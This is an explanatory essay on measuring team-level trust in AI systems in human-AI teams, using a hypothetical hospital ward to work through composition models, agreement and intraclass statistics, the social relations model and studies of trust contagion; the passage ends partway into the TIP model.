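| **"I"** | "I trust the AI" | "I trust my team" |
| **"We"** | "We trust the AI" | "We trust one another" |

Only Ana can say whether "I trust the AI" is true of her, but "We trust the AI" also asks her to judge Ben and Cy, and she may be wrong about them. Suppose all three nurses privately doubt the treatment system, and each has seen the others follow it without complaint. They might rate "I trust the AI" 2, 2 and 3, but "We trust the AI" 5, 6 and 5. Their answers to each item are similar, while the averages for the two items are 2.3 and 5.3. The first average reflects the nurses' own attitudes, and the second reflects their impressions of one another. The gap may be the most interesting finding, because a nurse who thinks everyone else trusts the system may not speak up about its mistakes.

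In 1998, the organizational psychologist David Chan described five composition models, which specify how a concept at one level, such as the individual, relates to a concept with essentially the same content at another, such as the group. The five models apply to trust in the treatment system as follows.

| Model | What the ward's value is |
|---|---|
| Additive | The average of "I trust the AI", whether or not the nurses agree |
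| Direct consensus | The average of "I trust the AI", but only if the nurses agree |
| Referent-shift consensus | The average of "We trust the AI", but only if the nurses agree |
| Dispersion | How far apart the nurses' answers are |
| Process | A pattern, such as trust falling after a failure and then recovering, that occurs in the ward as it does in a nurse |

None of the rows includes "I trust my team". The trustee in that statement is the team, not the AI, so averaging trust in the AI across a ward does not measure trust in the team. A study that averages answers to "I trust the AI" has measured the team's average trust in the AI, and calling the result "team trust" confuses the two.

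Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise treat trust in AI as existing at both the individual and the team level, and recommend studying how much members' trust differs. The way members' scores are used to represent the team can change the results. Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, describe how researchers have represented a team's personality by its members' average score, the variation between them or the lowest score. In one study they cite, team performance was related to average conscientiousness, but for extraversion it was related to the variation between members. Those results are about personality, but there is no obvious reason why trust should be simpler. Researchers should choose how to represent the team before seeing the data, based on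 how the team works. For example, the lowest score makes sense if one distrustful nurse can block a treatment.

### Scales written for teams of people

The obvious starting point is a scale already used for human teams. Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Dorothy Leidner used eight items in their 1999 study of trust in global virtual teams, whose members work together from different countries. The table paraphrases the items and shows what happens to each when one member is an AI system.

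| What the item is about | With an AI member |
|---|---|
| Whether members have integrity | Works if nurses accept that a system can have integrity |
| Whether I can rely on the people I work with | Works if "people" becomes "members" |
| Whether the people in the group are trustworthy overall | Works with the same change |
| Whether we consider one another's feelings | Unclear who "we" are |
| Whether the people in the group are friendly | Becomes a question about the tone of the system's messages |
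| Whether the group has team spirit | Probably makes nurses think only of one another |
| Whether members seem to lack confidence in the group | Unclear whether the system's own confidence counts |
| Whether we have confidence in one another | Works in one direction only, unless AI systems can trust |

Even for human teams, a single average combines two of Chan's models, because some items concern what "I" can do and others what "we" are like. Friendliness and team spirit are closer to liking and cohesion than to trust.

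The item about feelings works least well when the team includes an AI system. Ana could answer only about Ben, but then she wouldn't be rating the whole team. She could also answer about whether the system is considerate of her, or whether she is considerate of it. Ana and Ben might both answer 6 with different members in mind, and the researcher would see perfect agreement. The item makes sense only if it names the people, as in "The nurses on this ward consider one another's feelings."

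Another option is to ask about behavior that both people and machines can show. "Members of this team adjust when another member is overloaded" could be true of Ben, who takes over a patient, and of the monitoring system, which could hold back non-urgent messages. Such items leave out the emotional side of trust between colleagues, but a researcher can measure that with separate items about the nurses.

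Some moral questions still apply to automated systems. In a 2026 experiment summarized by Purdue University, people leading mixed teams lost trust in AI agents with low ability or low integrity, and they reacted more strongly to low integrity. But the leaders gave human members a baseline of trust because humans can adapt, while they judged the agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. A 5 for Ben and a 5 for the treatment system may therefore reflect different standards, even if the item is worded the same way.

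*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two scales, each written from the start in one version about an AI partner and one about a human partner. The first covers how capable a partner is of cooperating, based on qualities such as being predictable, making its intentions clear and knowing its own limits. The second covers the sense of being a team, with separate parts for the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the AI partner's. In three studies with 409 people in total, both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. They measure cooperation rather than trust, and each answer is one person's perception. Attig and colleagues also argue that people won't feel part of a team with an AI system unless they see it as pursuing goals to some degree. On the ward, a nurse who sees the treatment system as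 a reference book may find the questions about teaming meaningless.

Wording is only one of the measurement choices that affect results. In *Measuring team trust*, Feitosa, Grossman and colleagues (2020) combined 118 studies, with a total sample of 7,738, and found that the link between team trust and performance depended partly on the time lag between measuring the two. Comparing two scales across studies is therefore risky if the studies also measured performance at different times. A researcher who changed the items for an AI member and measured performance a month later than earlier studies did could not tell which change produced a different result. Ulfert and colleagues cite Feitosa and colleagues for the broader criticism that averaging self-reports often ignores the different dimensions of trust and may not capture how it changes.

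### Trust in the team and trust in its members

Researchers have also written scales for teams that include machines. In the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, people rate statements such as "The human team member is dependable" and "Team communication is reliable". Other items cover the supervisor, the task, the physical environment and the person's own knowledge of the task. The scale is a good checklist of what could go wrong in a mission, but an average of the answers would not measure trust in anything in particular. Ana's score could fall because of Ben, the lighting or her own lack of practice.

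Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* that teams larger than one person and one machine need their own measures of team trust. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025), as its title indicates, validates a scale and models trust in the team from trust in its members. If such a model worked well in general, researchers could calculate team trust from the older measures of trust in individual members instead of asking about the team directly.

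A single formula is unlikely to work for every team. Hunt and colleagues take as a working hypothesis that trust in the whole system can be no higher than trust in its least trusted component. If Ana's trust were .9 in Ben, .8 in the treatment system and .4 in the monitoring system, her trust in the team would be at most .4, whereas an average would give .7. They add that only the members a task uses matter, so the limit would be .8 for a job that needed just Ben and the treatment system.

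But how much Ana should trust the team also depends on how its members share the work. Suppose she believes that Ben and the treatment system are each right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If a patient is safe only when both are right, she should expect success in .8 × .8 = 64% of cases. If the patient is safe when at least one of them is right, she should expect 1 − (.2 × .2) = 96%. Using her trust in the weakest member, or any weighted average of her trust in the two, would give 80% in both cases. So Ana could reasonably trust a team more than she trusts anyone in it, as people often do with a good team of fallible colleagues.

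A researcher should therefore ask about the team's trust directly, as well as about each member's. If a formula predicts the answers about the team on one ward, it may save time on other wards that organize their work the same way.

### Questions for the night shift

Ana could rate each of the statements below from 1 to 7. Ben would rate the same statements, with Ana's name in place of his.

| Statement | Trustee | What it adds |
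|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the treatment system's recommendations for children." | One AI system | Trust in the system where it is weakest |
| "I can trust the monitoring system to warn me when a patient gets worse." | The other AI system | A separate answer for each system |
| "I can trust Ben to question a recommendation that looks wrong." | One colleague | Whether she expects him to catch mistakes |
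| "When Ben and the treatment system choose a treatment, I can trust the result." | A pair she is not in | Her view of how Ben uses the system |
| "I can trust our night team (Ben, me and both AI systems) to act in time when a patient gets worse." | The whole team | Her trust in the team, with its members named |
| "The nurses on this shift trust the treatment system." | The same AI system, with the nurses as trustor | Her impression of the shared view |

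Each of the first five statements names a task, because trust in a team to act quickly is different from trust in it to choose the right drug. Naming the task also helps when goals conflict. The National Academies committee notes that most research on trust assumes a shared goal, although people working together can come to have different goals. Ana may trust the team to treat infections quickly but not to conserve the hospital's strongest antibiotics.

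The sixth statement is useful only alongside Ana's and Ben's own ratings of the system, which show whether her impression is right. For the relations that start from an AI system, the researcher could check the records for how often the monitoring system pages the doctor as well as the nurse on duty, separately for Ana and Ben.

These six statements are untested, and a researcher would need to check them as carefully as any other new scale. The human-team scales set a reasonable standard. *Trust Scale Validation* (Adams, 2006), a report for Canada's defense research agency, describes a separate study of how well two trust scales work, one of them for teams. An easy first step is to have a few nurses answer aloud and say whom they had in mind. This could reveal, before the survey, that Ana's "night team" includes the doctor on call. Webb and Hunt cite research in which people defined the words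 in trust questionnaires differently and found some of the questions ambiguous, and they suggest giving everyone the same briefing and definitions.

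## Testing whether individual answers describe the team

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy have each rated the statement "I can trust our team to act in time when a patient gets worse". A researcher can average the three answers even if the nurses have never discussed the matter or hold opposite views. But calling the average "the team's trust" implies that the nurses share a view. Researchers check this with statistics from organizational psychology. rwg measures how closely the members of a team agree, while ICC(1) and ICC(2) indicate whether teams differ from one another. A set of answers can score high on rwg and low on the other two.

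### Shared views and patterns of difference

Kozlowski and Klein (2000), in *A Multilevel Approach to Theory and Research in Organizations*, sort the properties of teams by where they come from. A global property, such as the number of nurses on a ward, belongs to the team directly, so if the nurses give different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. A shared property starts as something individual members think or feel and becomes common to all of them. A configural property also starts with individuals but is a pattern in how they differ, such as the mix of ages on a ward or the gap between its most and least trusting nurses.

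Researchers in this field usually define team trust as a shared property, so Kozlowski and Klein expect them to explain how the members came to think alike and then to show that they do. Members' views may converge because they work through the same events, talk about them and follow the same leader, or because those who see things differently leave. If the night nurses never meet the day nurses, there is little reason to expect the whole ward to share one view.

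Evidence that a team shares a level of trust has to come from its members' individual answers. A researcher who asks only the head nurse how much the ward trusts the system can't tell whether anyone else agrees.

Kozlowski and Klein call an average without consensus ambiguous because very different sets of answers can produce it. In the earlier example, the ward that answered 4, 4, 4 and the ward that answered 7, 4, 1 both average 4. Kozlowski and Klein advise describing a configural property with a statistic that suits the theory, such as the lowest score, the highest score or the spread. A researcher who expects a pattern of differences doesn't need to show agreement.

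### Agreement within one team

The usual measure of agreement comes from *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias* (James, Demaree and Wolf, 1983), a report for the US Navy that builds on earlier work by R. H. Finn. The measure compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread expected if everybody answered at random.

In a larger ward, eleven nurses answer one question on a scale from 1 to 5. Three choose 5, five choose 4 and three choose 3, so the average is 4. Six nurses are each one point from the average, so the squared distances add up to 6. Dividing by 10, one less than the number of nurses, gives a variance of 0.6.

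If the nurses answered at random and every option was equally likely, the average would be 3. The options' squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. (For a scale with A options, the variance of random answering is (A² − 1)/12.) The agreement score is:

rwg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answering)

For the eleven nurses, this gives 1 − 0.6/2 = .70. A score of 1 means the answers are identical, and 0 means they are as scattered as random answers.

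The score can also be negative. On a seven-point scale the variance of random answering is 4, while the ratings 7, 4 and 1 have a variance of 9, so rwg is −1.25. James and colleagues treat negative values as sampling error and set them to 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, points out that this discards information, because a negative value often means that the group has split into subgroups that disagree.

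For a questionnaire with J items, researchers use the average variance of the items to get a per-item score, r, and then calculate:

rwg(j) = J × r / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

The formula for rwg(j) has the same form as the formula for Cronbach's alpha, and its value rises with the number of items in the same way. Suppose two nurses answer eight items on a five-point scale. They differ by two points on six items and agree on the other two. Their average variance is 1.5, so their per-item score is .25, but their rwg(j) is .73, which many researchers would accept as agreement. O'Neill warns that scales with many items almost always show very high agreement by this measure.

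### What counts as random answering

The eleven nurses' score of .70 depends on the assumption that people with no real agreement would choose every option equally often. James and colleagues doubted that this is always realistic. People tend to choose answers that sound good, or the middle of the scale when a question is unclear, so their answers can cluster without any real agreement. James and colleagues therefore worked out the variance for several other patterns of answering, called null distributions.

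| How people would answer without real agreement | Share choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Variance | rwg for the eleven nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option equally likely | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2.00 | .70 |
| Drawn to the middle | 11%, 22%, 33%, 22%, 11% | 1.33 | .55 |
| Slightly drawn to high ratings | 5%, 15%, 20%, 35%, 25% | 1.34 | .55 |
| Moderately drawn to high ratings | 0%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 35% | 0.90 | .33 |
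| Strongly drawn to high ratings | 0%, 0%, 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.44 | −.36 |

The last row is implausible for this ward, because people with such a strong shared bias would have given more similar answers than these nurses did. The other rows are all possible, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Answers may cluster around 4 because the nurses think the team is good, or because they think 4 is the polite answer.

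Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, reviewed published work and found that researchers in organizational science had relied largely on the equal-chances assumption in the first row. They also see a conflict of interest, since the person who chooses the null distribution usually hopes to find agreement and the first row gives the highest score. They advise looking for pressures on the answers that are unrelated to what is being rated. For example, people tend to be lenient when they can be identified or are rating someone above them.

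Nurses who think that management can trace their answers, or who know that the hospital paid a lot for an AI system, may lean toward high ratings of their trust in it. Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the most popular trust questionnaire skews positive, which is another reason to include a skewed null distribution. But Meyer and colleagues call it a mistake to choose one just because the system is good and deserves high ratings, since a shared opinion that rests on the system's real quality is true agreement.

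James and colleagues recommend choosing the plausible null distributions in advance, using evidence other than the answers, and reporting the range of scores they produce. For the eleven nurses, a researcher who expected at most a slight lean toward high ratings would report a range of .55 to .70.

That range includes values on both sides of the customary cutoff of .70. According to O'Neill, the cutoff came from little more than a phone call in 1987, and part of its later justification is a doubtful analogy with reliability. In *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement*, LeBreton and Senter (2008) instead proposed bands that classify .51 to .70 as moderate agreement and .71 to .90 as strong. By these bands, the eleven nurses agree moderately under either null distribution.

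Other indices lead to different conclusions about the same answers. The nurses' average distance from the mean is 0.55 points, well within a proposed limit of 0.83 for five-point scales. Another index, awg, accounts for answers having less room to vary near the end of a scale. For the nurses it is .64, which its developers class as weak agreement. On a five-point scale awg needs at least four people, so it would not work for Ana, Ben and Cy. O'Neill advises reporting several indices from different families and not treating any one cutoff as pass or fail.

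### Whether teams differ from one another

Even strong agreement doesn't show that a view belongs to the team. Every nurse in a hospital may rate their trust in the treatment system at about 4 because they all use the same system and had the same training. Ana and Ben would then agree no more with each other than with a nurse from another ward.

The table gives invented answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, from two hospitals with three wards each.

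| Ward | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 2 |
| East | 4, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 4 |
| South | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| rwg in every ward | .83 | .83 |
| ICC(1) | −.29 | .89 |

All six wards have the same rwg because, in each, two nurses gave the same answer and the third was one point away. But the wards in the first hospital gave nearly the same answers as each other, while in the second, knowing a nurse's ward helps a lot in predicting that nurse's answer.

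The intraclass correlation, or ICC, captures this difference. Field (2005) explains the general idea with anxiety in twins. Both twins have a score on the same measure, and the ICC shows how alike the scores within a pair are. For teams, ICC(1) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With k people in each team, researchers usually estimate it from two quantities. B is k times the variance of the team averages, and W is the average variance within teams:

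ICC(1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

In the second hospital, the ward averages are 1.33, 3.33 and 4.67. Their variance is 2.81, so B is 8.44. W is 0.33, and ICC(1) is 8.11/9.11 = .89. In the first hospital, B is only 0.11, less than W, so the estimate is negative. A negative estimate means that team averages differ less than they would if answers were assigned to teams at random, and researchers usually treat it as zero.

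ICC(2) is the reliability of the team averages. If three different nurses from each ward had answered, ICC(2) estimates how closely the new averages would have followed the old ones. It depends on ICC(1) and the number of people per team:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

This is the same formula as the one for several questionnaire items, with people in place of items. A team average can therefore be reliable even if each person's answer is a poor guide to the team, as long as enough people answer. For the second hospital, ICC(2) is .96.

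A high rwg with an ICC(1) near zero has at least two explanations. People in every team may have formed the same opinion for good reasons, or almost anyone may give the same answer to the question. Most questions about trust are evaluative, meaning they ask people to judge something as good or bad, and Klein, Conn and colleagues (2001) found in *Is everyone in agreement?* that evaluative survey items produced high agreement within groups.

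A researcher can check for this second explanation by repeatedly shuffling people into pretend teams and calculating how much the members of each team agree. If pretend teams agree as much as real ones, there is no sign that working together brought people's answers closer. In either case a study of the first hospital couldn't show that wards with more trust do better, because no ward there has noticeably more trust than another.

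### Team trust averaged from two people

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, measured team trust with the eight items by Jarvenpaa and Leidner. In their second study, teams of three worked on a product design through text chat, and in about half of the teams one member posed as an AI system. They calculated each team's trust score by averaging the marketing expert's and the designer's answers. They excluded the answers of the third member, who played the AI system in the human-AI teams.

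Before averaging, Georganta and Ulfert calculated all three statistics for 106 teams.

| Measure | rwg(j) | ICC(1) | ICC(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team trust | .88 | .11 (p = .139) | .19 |
| Trust in the other members | .81 to .82 | .17 to .29 (p < .05) | .28 to .45 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of members | .80 | .24 (p < .05) | .39 |
| Perceived similarity to members | .74 | −.01 (p = .531) | −.02 |

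The two members of each team agreed closely on team trust by the usual standard, but only 11% of the variation in answers lay between teams (ICC(1) = .11). If teams did not differ at all, chance would produce an ICC(1) at least this large about 14% of the time (p ≈ .14). With 106 pairs of answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.08 to .29.

Georganta and Ulfert averaged the answers anyway because all four measures exceeded the recommended rwg cutoff of .70, and they describe averaging as a common method. They averaged perceived similarity on the same grounds, although its ICC(1) was slightly below zero, which means that two members of the same team were no more alike in their answers about similarity than two people from different teams.

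Their decision follows common practice, and rwg does measure whether members agree. But the .88 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A single team that scored .88 on eight items would have a per-item score of only .48. If we assume that people without real agreement would still lean slightly toward high ratings, that team's rwg(j) falls from .88 to about .69. The .88 is an average across teams, so these figures are only a guide. That lean is plausible because the average rating of team trust was 4.25 out of 5. Ratings that high also leave little room for disagreement.

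The ICC(2) of .19 is the bigger problem for anyone using the team averages. It means that about four-fifths of the variation in those averages reflects which two people answered and how they happened to answer that day. This noise weakens the averages' correlation with any other measure. If team trust had a true correlation of .50 with a perfectly measured outcome, the study would on average find a correlation of about .50 × √.19 = .22. Failing to find an effect on these averages is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

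More raters would help, but a team that varies this little needs a lot of them. With an ICC(1) of .11, the formula gives:

| People answering in each team | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2) | .20 | .27 | .38 | .55 | .70 |

The .20 differs from the published .19 only because of rounding. Reaching .70, a common minimum for reliability, would take answers from about 19 people per team, far more than a three-person team has. If ICC(1) were .25, seven people per team would be enough.

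Small teams therefore need measures on which teams differ more. Klein and colleagues found more variation between groups when items asked about the group than when they asked about the individual, but the team trust items in this study already referred to "my team". Time together may matter more than wording. The members met for the first time in the experiment, which took about an hour and a half, and communicated only by text. Kozlowski and Klein argue that a shared view grows out of interaction, so these teams had little chance to develop one. A ward team of three that has worked together for a year might have developed one, which the same statistics could test.

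### Counting answers that are not independent

Some researchers analyze each person's answers instead of team averages. They still have to allow for similarity within teams, which statisticians call clustering. If nurses on the same ward resemble one another, the second nurse's answer partly repeats the first one's.

Suppose a hospital group gives one version of the treatment system to 20 wards and another to 20 others, and 20 nurses on each ward rate their trust in it. That makes 800 answers. With k nurses per ward, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is:

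effective sample = number of answers / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

If ICC(1) is .11, the effective sample size is 800/3.09, or about 259. Treating all 800 answers as independent would understate the uncertainty in the comparison by a factor of about 1.8. A test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would then find a difference between equally trusted versions about 26% of the time.

Team size matters as much as the ICC. In Georganta and Ulfert's second study, 212 people answered in pairs, so the same ICC(1) of .11 would still leave the equivalent of about 191 independent respondents. In big wards, clustering is a large problem even when the ICC(1) looks negligible or is not statistically significant.

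The formula applies when everybody on a ward gets the same version. If half of the nurses on each ward used each version, the researcher could compare colleagues with each other, and the differences between wards would largely cancel out. A weakness of that design is that Ana could tell Ben what she thinks of her version. In either design, a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between wards and between nurses separately, will usually estimate the uncertainty more accurately than a test that ignores wards.

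### Separating the rater, the system and the pair

Agreement is harder to interpret when people rate several trustees. In Georganta and Ulfert's measure of trust in the other members, the designer rated the marketing expert and the developer, while the marketing expert rated the designer and the developer. The two raters' averages could differ because one rater is more trusting, because one colleague is more trustworthy, or because two of the members get on well.

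The social relations model, developed by the psychologist David Kenny, separates these reasons. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater effect + target effect + pair effect

The rater effect is how much a person trusts everyone in general, and the target effect is how much everyone trusts a given member. The pair effect is what remains, such as Ana's trust in Ben beyond what her rater effect and his target effect would predict.

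Here is the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cy, who rate the ward's two AI systems on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Treatment system | Monitoring system | Nurse's average | Rater effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Cy | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| **System's average** | **5.0** | **4.0** | **4.5** | |
| **Target effect** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** | | |

The overall average is 4.5. Ana's average and the treatment system's average are each half a point higher. From these effects alone, we would expect Ana to rate the treatment system 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5. She rated it 6, so her pair effect is +0.5. The other pair effects are calculated the same way.

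| Pair effect | Treatment system | Monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cy | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Ana and Ben both rate the treatment system two points higher than the other system, though Ben is a harsher rater and gives different numbers. Cy trusts the other system more. Reporting that the nurses trust the treatment system more, 5 against 4, would match the averages but misrepresent Cy's view.

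Squaring the effects and adding them up shows how much each kind contributes. The squared distances of the six ratings from 4.5 add up to 5.5, of which pair effects make up 3.0 (55%), target effects 1.5 (27%) and rater effects 1.0 (18%). The 27% for the systems is probably too high, because pair effects this large would by themselves make the two systems' averages differ by about a point. A standard analysis would therefore estimate that none of the variation comes from one system being more trusted in general. A researcher would need ratings from more nurses to support a claim that one is.

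The pair effects also include measurement error. Cy may have good reason to prefer the monitoring system, or may have misread a question. To find out which, the researcher could ask the nurses again a week later, or ask several questions about each system, and see whether Cy's preference persists.

Kenny's model is most useful in a round-robin design, where every member of a team rates every other member. Researchers can then also estimate reciprocity, such as whether people who trust others a lot are trusted more themselves, or whether Ben trusts Ana more than his usual level if she trusts him more than hers. A round-robin analysis needs teams of at least four, and many of them for precise estimates. A team of three gives only six ratings, too few to separate the effects unless the researcher assumes that there is no reciprocity within pairs. The three nurses alone are therefore too few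 for a full analysis of their trust in one another.

Adding AI systems doesn't solve this, because they usually give no ratings. A team of four nurses and two AI systems has six members and 30 possible ratings. The nurses can supply 20 of them, 12 about one another and 8 about the systems. The other 10 would have to come from the AI systems. Without those 10, a researcher can still estimate how trusting each nurse is and how much trust each system attracts, as in the table above, but not how trusting an AI system is or whether trust between a nurse and a system is mutual. Reliability estimates from the systems' own records can't replace the missing ratings, because they measure something different from the nurses' ratings. Because there are four nurses, their ratings of one another still support the full analysis.

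### When the average does not describe the team

If the nurses don't agree, the researcher can check whether they hold two shared views where the study assumed one. Suppose the day nurses rate their trust in the team 5, 5 and 4 out of 5, and the night nurses rate it 2, 1 and 2. The rwg is −.48 for all six nurses but .83 within each shift. The averages of 4.7 for the day shift and 1.7 for the night shift describe the two groups well, while the ward's average of 3.2 describes neither. O'Neill warns that almost any set of answers will split into camps if a researcher looks for them afterwards. Shifts are a fair division because they existed before the survey.

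Without such a division, the choice depends on how the nurses work.

| What to report | When it suits the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The spread, with the average | The nurses have to decide together | Very imprecise with few people |
| The lowest score | One doubtful nurse is enough to get a recommendation checked | Tends to be lower in larger teams |
| Each nurse's rating | Nurses work alone or have different roles | Gives no single value for the team |

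The spread is itself a valid team measure, under what Chan calls a dispersion model. A researcher might predict that wards with a wide spread argue more about the system's advice. But three people give only a rough estimate of it. If the true standard deviation were 1 point, samples of three would often give values anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9. Researchers should report the average too, because a small spread may only mean that everyone answered near 1 or 5, where answers can't vary much.

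The lowest score is easy to explain, but it depends on the size of the team. If one nurse in ten rated the system 1, a ward of three nurses would have a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a ward of ten would have a 65% chance. Comparing the lowest scores would make the larger ward look more doubtful, although its nurses are no different on the whole. The lowest score also depends on one person's answer, so one misread question can change the result for the team.

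Separate ratings keep the most information. Georganta and Ulfert also used this option, repeating their analysis with each role's own rating of the team. Such an analysis describes how individual members see their team, so the right wording is "members reported" rather than "teams trusted". To protect privacy in small wards, the researcher can pool these ratings by role across many wards.

Discarding the wards that fail the test is a worse solution. A researcher who dropped every ward with an rwg below .70 would average only the wards where nurses agree, and might conclude that disagreement about the system is rare. One more row in a table could show how many wards fell below the cutoff and what happened on them.

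## Measuring how trust passes from one person or system to another

On Monday Ana and Ben each rate their trust in the treatment system 6 out of 7, and on Friday each rates it 4. The agreement statistics would show that they agree on both days, but not why their trust fell. Ben may have persuaded Ana to trust the system less, or both nurses may have watched it recommend a wrong dose and never discussed it. Only the first would be a third-party effect, a change in one person's trust in a system caused by what another person says or does about it.

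If both nurses saw the mistake, the hospital should look at the system, but if Ana is repeating Ben's opinion, it should first find out whether Ben is right, because one nurse's mistaken view could spread through the ward. Dorton's evidence that colleagues affect trust at work comes from incidents that people recalled.

### Telling influence from a shared cause

A researcher can start by keeping the nurses' experience separate. If Ana and Ben use the system in different rooms with different patients, neither sees the mistakes the other sees. This doesn't remove every shared cause of changes in trust, since an update that made the system worse would still lower both nurses' trust.

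The researcher can decide at random whether the colleague praises or criticizes the system. This usually takes a confederate, someone who poses as a participant but follows the researcher's script. If the opinion is assigned at random, it can't be a reaction to how the system has just behaved or to anything about the listener.

The researcher should also ask for one rating just before the conversation and one just after. Here are invented results for three groups of nurses who worked separately with the same system and then talked to a confederate.

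| What the colleague talks about | Trust before | Trust after | Change | Change compared with the rota group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the system | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Discusses the staff rota | 4.5 | 4.4 | −0.1 | – |
| Criticizes the system | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Trust fell slightly even among the nurses who heard only about the rota, perhaps because they were still thinking about a mistake they had seen earlier. The criticism therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9 fall. In the ratings taken before the conversation, the group who heard praise started 0.1 higher. A single rating at the end would have included that difference in the effect of the praise.

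Two details of the procedure affect what such a result means. If Ana gives her second rating aloud in front of the colleague, she may be agreeing out of politeness, so it is better to ask her in private and to record whether she checks the next recommendation. The colleague's scripted remark also matters, because it can be an opinion, such as "I don't trust it", or information that should change Ana's mind if it is true, such as "It gave a child an adult dose yesterday". Researchers can randomly assign the two remarks to different nurses to test whether nurses copy attitudes or learn from each other's experience.

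On a working ward, the researcher can't script conversations but can compare nurses who do and don't meet. Suppose Ben's trust rating on Monday predicts how Ana's trust changes by Tuesday. The researcher can check whether it predicts the change equally well for a nurse on another ward who uses the same system but never meets Ben. If it does, the system is the more likely cause. If it predicts only Ana's change, Ben's influence is more plausible, though the patients and manager he shares with Ana could also explain it.

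### Evidence that colleagues pass on trust

Erengin, Briker and de Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, studied how an employee's trust in an AI teammate relates to a human teammate's trust in it. They drew on social cognitive theory, which holds that people learn partly by watching others. In an online experiment, people with work experience judged how trustworthy an AI without a body was. In an observational study with rewards at stake, the researchers looked at how people behaved toward an AI with a body.

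In both studies, the teammate's view of the AI strongly predicted the employee's own view or behavior. The relationship disappeared when employees saw the teammate as less trustworthy.

Only the experiment can support a causal claim, and only about what the researchers randomly assigned. In the observational study, two people might treat the same AI alike simply because it had behaved the same way toward both. The result about less trustworthy teammates could also have another explanation. If employees formed their own opinions of the teammate, those with a low opinion may have been warier in general and listened less to anyone. A researcher could test this by also randomizing how trustworthy the teammate seems, for instance by having the confederate first make several good decisions or several bad ones.

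If the result holds, an average across a ward could hide most of the influence. Suppose half the nurses trust Ben and the other half ignore him, and each extra point of his trust in the system adds 0.6 points to the trust of those who trust him. The average effect would be about 0.3, which is too low for the nurses who trust Ben and too high for those who ignore him. A study of third-party effects therefore has to measure Ben's trust in the system, Ana's trust in the system and Ana's trust in Ben.

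*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) reports a study in which 42 participants played a game about allocating resources with an AI and a confederate, a teammate trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers measured lexical alignment, or how far people take up one another's words. They associate lower trust with more mirroring, which they interpret as a response to uncertainty.

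Using a scripted teammate is a better way to study influence than comparing real colleagues. But if each participant met only one version of the teammate, there were about 14 people per version, and a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Mirrored words are also an ambiguous sign of trust. Ana might repeat Ben's phrases because she agrees with him, because she is unsure of herself or because they are discussing the same patient. Researchers who use this measure should also ask participants for private trust ratings, to see whether their trust changed along with their vocabulary.

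Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust in, or distrust of, an AI teammate. They found that this contagion works through both social and cognitive processes, and that a trustworthy spreader can speed it up.

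On the ward, Ana might go along with Ben to avoid an argument, which would be a social process, or start looking for mistakes because he has warned her about them, which would be a cognitive one. The cognitive process would complicate measurement because Ben would be changing what Ana notices for herself. A researcher who recorded only the mistakes she reported would conclude that she lost trust through her own experience. By comparing her reports with the system's full record of mistakes, the researcher could find that the system had not become worse and that Ana had only become more alert.

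Interviews can't show how common or how strong these processes are. Duan and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with 40 people in linked pairs of teams, with two people and one AI system in each team. The teams flew simulated reconnaissance missions with remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Within a team, people came to trust or distrust the AI by working with it, while trust between teams was more vulnerable to distrust passed on by word of mouth. People also favored their own teammates when judging how far to trust whoever was spreading an opinion.

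So a complaint from another ward might lower Ana's trust in a system even though she trusts that ward's nurses less than her own colleagues. But the experiment was small. If all four people in each pair of teams were participants, the 40 people formed only ten pairs of teams, and the people within each pair influenced one another by design.

### A model for several people and several machines

Guo, Yang and Shi's (2023) trust inference and propagation (TIP) model uses equations to describe how teammates influence one another's trust. It extends Guo and Yang's one-person model, which predicts trust as α / (α + β), where α and β are tallies of good and bad experience. TIP also updates the tallies when a person hears about the machine without using it.

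When Ana works with a system herself, she updates her tallies much as in the earlier model, but once per session. The good tally rises by her weight for success times the share of tasks the system got right, and the bad tally rises by her weight for failure times the share it got wrong.

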